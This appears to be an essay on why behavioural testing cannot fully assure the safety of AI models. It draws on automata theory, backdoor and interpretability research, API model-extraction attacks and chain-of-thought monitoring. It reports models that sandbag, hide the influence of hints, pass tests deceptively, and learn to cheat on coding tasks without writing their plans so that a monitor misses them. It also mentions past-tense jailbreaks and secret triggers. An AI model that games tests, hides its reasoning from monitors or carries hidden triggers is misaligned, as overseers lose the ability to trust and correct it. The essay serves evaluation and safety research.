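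The bank can defend itself without detecting the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers and require proof that the contractor used them, or add random noise to each application to disrupt the hidden signal. The noise works only if the bank knows roughly how large the contractor's changes are. Further training is less promising, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make signature-based backdoors that survive it.

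### Whether interpretability can provide assurance

The argument that safety assurance needs interpretability starts from the limits of behavioural testing. If a trustworthy model and one that recognises tests give the same answers, more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them, but their internals may differ. Srivastava concludes that black-box tests alone cannot provide worst-case assurance when triggers are too rare in the tests, and lists interpretability as an extra safeguard, along with restrictions on the model's design, safeguards during training, and monitoring in use. The theorems show that behavioural tests need a supplement, but not that interpretability is the right one or that it would be enough.

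Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability would not be enough to find deceptive AI reliably. Current tools explain only part of a model's activations, and nobody knows whether the unexplained part matters. Researchers also rarely have a correct answer to check an explanation against. Failing to find deception is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Nanda did not think behavioural methods were reliable enough either, and recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

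The auditing experiments support this view of present tools. Probes and sparse autoencoders sometimes led auditors to faults, but in the sandbagging game the auditors could not rule out sandbagging even in the harmless models. Probes may also be easy to defeat. Li and colleagues reversed the original probes' rankings in all ten cases they tested by making small, targeted changes to the activations, without changing the model's replies. An ordinary user cannot change activations directly, but a developer who trained a model to pass a probe might produce a similar effect by accident.

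An imperfect probe can still be useful alongside other checks. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves deception, and a probe is right 90 per cent of the time on both deceptive and honest sessions. Only about one alarm in 112 will be genuine, so someone has to check the alarms by other means. Among the sessions that raise no alarm, about one in 9,000 involves deception, a ninefold reduction. But researchers have to measure how much deception the probe catches on known examples, which they usually create by instructing or training a model to deceive. If deception that arises on its own produces different activations, the probe may miss much more than 10 per cent of it.

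## Where the comparison between AI models and black boxes fails

*Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2016) defines a black box as a system about which no observer knows more than a finite list of its inputs and outputs. AI models seldom fit this definition, because their developers chose the architecture and the training data, and outsiders usually know something about both. Moore's theorems leave out most of this knowledge, so they can make testing look less informative than it is. The theorems also assume that the machine stays the same throughout the experiment and that nobody has adjusted it to pass. Where those assumptions fail, tests establish less than the theorems suggest.

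### What architecture and training reveal

A model's architecture rules out some functions before any test and makes others more likely. For example, suppose a single unit has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and switches on when w₁x + w₂y + b is greater than zero. There are 16 possible ways to respond to the four combinations of inputs, and the unit can produce 14 of them with suitable weights, but no weights will make it compute XOR or the opposite of XOR. If an engineer draws w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, about 55 per cent of the units will ignore their inputs and be always on or always off, compared with 12.5 per cent if all 16 responses were equally likely.

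Training data also narrow the possibilities. An evaluator cannot try all 10⁵⁰ ten-token phrases to find a secret trigger. But if the model could have learned the trigger only from a phrase that appeared word for word in its training data, and the data contain ten trillion tokens, there are at most ten trillion phrases to try. At a billion tests a second, that takes less than three hours. This method requires access to the data, and it fails if the trigger is a topic or a date instead of a fixed phrase, or if a saboteur edited the weights directly.

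Even a rough assumption about training data can make plain text more informative. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimated the size of models by asking them for the next word in well-known texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models memorise more, so they predict the next word correctly more often. After calibrating the method on 19 open models of known size, Nikolić used it to set lower bounds for 21 models of unpublished size. The bounds assume that famous texts are about equally common in every developer's data and that size affects memorisation more than other differences between models do. If models varied widely in training time but not in size, the method would measure training time instead.

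### Recovering weights through an interface

Researchers who know what kind of network they are querying can sometimes work out its weights, a process called model extraction. ReLU networks are good targets because their output is piecewise linear, with bends where units switch on or off. Suppose a box contains one unit that computes 3·max(0, 2x − 4). The output is 6 when x is 3 and 12 when x is 4, so the slope is 6 and the line reaches zero at x = 2. A researcher who knows that the box holds a single ReLU unit of this form can conclude that it computes 6·max(0, x − 2) for every x. The separate weights 3 and 2 stay unknown, but any weights that give the same slope and bend compute the same function.

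In a deeper network, researchers recover the first layer from its bends, calculate what that layer passes on, and then treat the next layer as the first. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) traces this attack to a 2020 paper and reports that it now also works on some image-recognition networks. Depth was an obstacle for several years. The best method before *Navigating the Deep* (2025) could not recover any layer beyond the third in a network with eight hidden layers. That paper's method recovered at least 93 per cent of the effective weights in each deeper layer, given exact knowledge of the layers before it.

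These attacks required the researcher to know the number and width of the layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed that requirement for fully connected ReLU networks. They guess a layer's width, starting at one, and increase the guess until it fits. If the guess is three units too wide, for example, the weights they recover for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. They recovered the correct architecture of every network they tested.

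All this requires precise numerical outputs, and the task is harder if the interface returns only a label, such as "dog" or "car". Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that some units in trained networks almost never switch on or off, and that the number of queries needed to see them switch grows exponentially with depth. Their workaround produces a copy that gives the same outputs as long as those units stay in their usual state. *Normal Alignment* (2026) has since improved a different step of the label-only attack, the one that finds the signs of the weights. The rarely switching units matter most for safety, because a unit that switches on only for a secret trigger would look like one that never switches on, and the copy could leave it out.

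Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) also extracted the last layer of a commercial language model, as they report in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The last layer of such a model turns a list of a few thousand numbers, whose length is the model's width, into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. Every full list of scores is therefore a combination of a few thousand fixed patterns. The researchers collected lists of scores until further lists added no new pattern, which revealed the width, and then calculated the layer's weights from the same kind of data.

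The interface gave log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token, an option called logit bias. If raising a token's score by 20 puts it 15 above a reference token, its original score was 5 below the reference token's. Carlini and colleagues repeated this for the whole vocabulary. They recovered the last layer's weights only up to an invertible matrix, the same freedom as in Kalman's theorem. In LLaMA 65B, an open model of similar design, the last layer holds about 0.4 per cent of the weights. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

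OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Most providers now return the log-probability of only the token the model produced, and have removed logit bias. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, showed that a model's approximate dimensions can still be estimated under these restrictions. They used prompts that make the next token very unpredictable, so that repeated sampling reveals the probabilities of many tokens. Across 32 open models, their estimates of width were off by 23 per cent on average. They also estimated depth and total size from response times, with an average error of about 53 per cent for models above three billion parameters.

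In the largest recent advance, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a complete transformer block, consisting of an attention layer and the feed-forward network after it (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*). The copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1 per cent even when the original ran at low numerical precision.

| Work | What the researchers recovered | Access they needed | Cost |
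|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | last layer of babbage, an OpenAI model | log-probabilities and logit bias | $12 |
| Ellis and colleagues | approximate width, depth and size | one log-probability per token, response times | over 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters |
| Shen and colleagues | a ReLU network with about 55,000 parameters | exact outputs for any numerical input | about 8 million queries, 44 minutes |
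| Zheng and colleagues | a transformer block with about a million parameters | full output vector for any numerical input, known architecture | a quarter to half a query per parameter |

Moore's bound for a machine with only ten states was about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ steps. The ReLU and transformer attacks take far less work because they target a much narrower class than "any machine with n states". They do not yet threaten a whole commercial model. Zheng and colleagues used artificial blocks and could feed them any numbers. A customer can only enter tokens, and so cannot change an input slightly to look for a bend in the output. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) assumes that nobody expects to copy a multi-billion-parameter model through queries. An evaluator who needs the weights would do better to ask the developer for them.

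### Asking a simpler question

Evaluators rarely need to identify a model completely. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby advised the investigator of a very large box to ask for what he really wants to know, "and not for what he thinks ...". His example was an astronomer studying a cluster of 20,000 stars. A full account of what the cluster will do would fill many volumes with tables of positions, but the astronomer probably wants to know only whether it will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc.

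Homomorphisms make this advice precise. A homomorphism gives every state of a machine a new label, and several states may share one. The result is a simpler machine if the relabelled table is still single-valued. An isomorphism is the special case in which no two states share a label. One of Ashby's examples has five states and four inputs:

| Input | from a | from b | from c | from d | from e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
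| i | b | a | b | c | a |
| j | a | b | c | b | c |
| k | a | b | b | e | d |
| l | b | c | a | e | e |

We can picture a lamp that is off in states a, b and c and on in states d and e. An observer who sees only the lamp, and does not distinguish i from j or k from l, gets a much smaller table:

| Input | from lamp off | from lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| i or j | off | off |
| k or l | off | on |

Every cell is single-valued, so the simplified machine is determinate. Its four cells are enough to show, without the other machine's 20, that the lamp can never come back on after going out.

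Merging states can make a determinate machine appear indeterminate. Ashby described another five-state machine, with no input, in which a goes to e, c goes to a, d goes to b, and b and e stay where they are. An observer who merges a, b and c into one state, and d and e into another, will find that the first sometimes leads to itself and sometimes to the second.

A benchmark result merges contexts in a similar way. The statement that a model refuses requests for weapons advice treats thousands of differently worded prompts as one context. This is sound only if the model responds to all of them alike. Some models did not, and complied with harmful requests when researchers put them in the past tense. If the responses differ, the evaluator can still report an average refusal rate, but that rate will depend on the mix of prompts.

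Ashby used multiplication to explain how knowledge can be partial and yet complete in itself. Whether a product is odd or even depends only on whether each factor is odd or even, so four facts cover every pair of whole numbers. The products 2 × 2, 2 × 4, 4 × 2 and 4 × 4 are also four facts, but they don't cover any other pair, such as 4 × 8. A tester with a sealed calculator could try one pair for each combination of odd and even, and find that all four answers were correctly odd or even. These results would show that the same is true for every pair only if the tester already knew that whether the calculator's answer is odd or even depends only on whether each input is odd or even.

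### What a single property costs to check

The amount of testing needed to check one property depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. An evaluator can use 400 independent tests to estimate how often a machine fails on inputs from a given distribution, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. That number is enough whether the machine has four states or 10^500,000. One test is enough to show that the machine can fail, once someone has found the right input, but showing that it never fails can take as long as identifying the machine, as with the combination lock.

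Questions with few possible answers also take little testing to answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews a method that can identify, with more than 95 per cent accuracy, which of 42 known model versions is behind an interface. Choosing among 42 versions takes about 5.4 bits of information, while the weights of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example contain 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The paper also cites Gao and colleagues, who asked only whether companies offering Meta's Llama models were running Meta's published weights. With about ten samples per prompt, they found that 11 of 31 services behaved differently from the originals.

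An evaluator who can see the probabilities of all possible next tokens can use the geometry of a model's last layers as a signature. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains that a typical model first scales its internal list of numbers to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere, and then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse. If outputs lie on a model's ellipse, that is evidence that they came from that model. Evaluators can use this to check that a company has deployed the model they tested, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe.

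### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as proof that nobody can verify the safety of an AI system. The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program's input-output behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which hold for all programs or for none.

No program can always tell whether another program will ever print a certain harmful word. If one could, a programmer could use it to find out whether any program P ever finishes. The programmer would write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints the word, so the word would appear only if P finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every P, whether P finishes.

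The proof requires programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory. A language model with fixed weights and a limited context window computes each token in a bounded number of steps, and it has finitely many contexts. A program could therefore check any property of the model's answers up to a given length by going through every case, and Rice's theorem does not rule this out. But there may be 10^500,000 contexts, which is too many to check in practice. Access to the weights can make checking faster, but not always fast enough. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

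An agent that can write programs, run them and store files without limit is closer to the machines Rice considered. Whether it ever takes a particular action may depend on whether a program it has written ever finishes. A developer can avoid this problem by stopping the agent after a fixed number of steps, for example 1,000.

The theorem also applies to a checker that has the program's complete code, so it limits inspection as much as testing. But it rules out only a method that works for every program. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, especially if they design it to make the proof easy.

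### Written reasoning and self-reports

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Ashby's experimenter would have treated this as an extra dial that might show part of the box the other dials do not. A dial wired to a component is reliable because of the wiring, but a model generates its written reasoning token by token, as it does its answers, so nothing guarantees that the reasoning is reliable.

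A model's written reasoning has one advantage over most testimony because it becomes part of the context and so helps determine what the model writes next. If a task is too long for the model to complete in a single pass, it has to put the intermediate results somewhere, and the written text is the obvious place. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that when a task required written reasoning, models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor that read it.

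A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer when the task does not require such reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Suppose a hint sways 10 per cent of a model's answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in a quarter of those cases and in no others. If the reasoning does not mention the hint, the chance that the hint swayed the answer falls only from 10 to 7.7 per cent.

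Asking a model to explain itself afterwards has similar problems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. The model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. Its activations showed two parallel routes, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. The answer, 95, was correct, but the explanation did not match how the model had computed it. The model was probably repeating an explanation from textbooks, much as Block's machine repeats Aunt Bertha's replies from its table.

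The hacking exercises with Mythos 5 showed the same gaps in a more serious setting. Neither the model's written reasoning nor its answers to questions reliably predicted what it would do. Written reasoning is therefore much better at revealing misconduct than at ruling it out. If a model writes down a plan to cheat and then carries it out, the plan is strong evidence that an ordinary dial would not have provided. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and used a second model to look for cheating. The second model caught 95 per cent of certain cheats when it could read the reasoning, but only 60 per cent when it saw just the actions.

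### A box that changes

Ashby's experimenter settled the list of inputs before the first test. If someone adds a third button to a box with four states and two buttons, the table gains four cells, which can't be filled in from the eight already completed. A company similarly adds inputs to an AI agent whenever it connects the agent to a new database or lets it read email. The tokens are the same as before, but they arrive in combinations that the earlier tests did not include.

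Connecting parts can also produce behaviour that separate tests of the parts did not reveal. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* explains that an experimenter who knows the complete table of every box and how the boxes are connected can predict the behaviour of the whole. Surprises come from incomplete knowledge of the parts. Ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases, but they combine to form a solid, which nobody could predict from knowing only that each is a gas. Suppose an evaluator has tested a model in conversation, and an engineer has tested a payment program on orders typed by people. If the model sends the program an order that no person would type, the program may respond with an error message that no evaluator ever showed the model, which would put both in untested cells of their tables.

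Updates shorten the time available for any experiment. An evaluator needs 30 million tests without a failure to bring the upper limit on a failure rate down to one in ten million, which takes a month at a million tests a day. If the developer releases a new version every two weeks, the next version will arrive before testing of the current one is finished. The evaluator cannot simply combine the results from successive versions, because the latest change may have introduced a fault.

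An evaluator may not know that a model has changed. The method Gao and colleagues used to compare Llama services could also detect a change in one service over time. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* notes that statistical tests on text do not reliably detect quantisation, in which a provider stores the weights with fewer bits to save money.

### Training against the tests

The rule of three assumes that nobody chose the model because of its test results. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses, and gives each one a separate set of 3,000 tests. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, but the chance that at least one version does so is 64 per cent. If the developer releases that version and publishes its test record, the 95 per cent confidence limit is no longer valid. A fresh set of 3,000 tests would restore it,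 provided that the developer uses the set only once and does not make more versions whenever it reveals a failure.

Training directly on the tests weakens them as evidence more than choosing among versions does. Moore's Theorem 2 gives no reason to expect that anyone would build the machine that passes a given experiment and misbehaves afterwards. But training on an experiment is a search for machines that pass it, whether or not they have learned the general lesson. The developer may well have made the model safer by correcting the faults that the tests revealed, but the same tests can't show this.

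Developers can spoil written reasoning as evidence in the same way. Baker and colleagues went on to penalise their model whenever the monitor found a plan to cheat in its reasoning. This stopped some of the cheating at first, but with enough training the model cheated without writing down its plans, so the monitor missed it. The researchers recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. A developer who follows this advice and finds bad intentions in the reasoning has to forgo the most obvious remedy, which is to penalise them.

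A developer can train against a test without meaning to. If engineers try several methods and keep the one with the best safety score, they have selected for that score even though no method used the tests as training data. To judge how far to trust a result, an outside evaluator should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested and what it did after each failure.

### Which classical results carry over

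Some of the classical results hold for AI models as theorems. Others describe a real danger, but an evaluator cannot use them to work out how much testing is enough, so they serve only as warnings. A few do not apply, or apply only to certain systems.

| Classical result | Status for AI models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour does not determine a unique mechanism | theorem | even successful extraction leaves equivalent sets of weights |
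| After any finite experiment, some machine would match the record and then behave differently (Moore's Theorem 2) | theorem for any realistic test of outputs alone | the limit on a model's size is too loose to exclude such machines |
| The search for an arbitrary hidden trigger grows exponentially with its length | theorem for deliberate triggers, warning for accidental ones | training makes some triggers much likelier than others |
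| Inputs must vary enough to reveal every parameter | warning | nobody can calculate how much variety a language model requires |
| Harmless outputs can accompany a growing hidden fault | warning | the exact test for this applies to linear systems |
| A test can destroy information about the starting state (Moore's Theorem 1) | does not apply if the evaluator can copy and restore everything that matters | it returns when an agent acts on the outside world |
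| A long enough experiment identifies any machine of known maximum size | true but useless | the experiment would be impossibly long |
| No program can decide a non-trivial property of all programs (Rice) | does not apply to a model with bounded context and output | the obstacle there is cost |

Which triggers testers need to look for depends on who might have put them there. A developer who controlled the whole training process, and trusts everyone involved, can reasonably concentrate on triggers that the model could have learned from the data. A government that receives a finished model from a supplier it does not trust has to assume that someone may have chosen a trigger because testers would not think of it. Testers then face the exponential search that Moore described.
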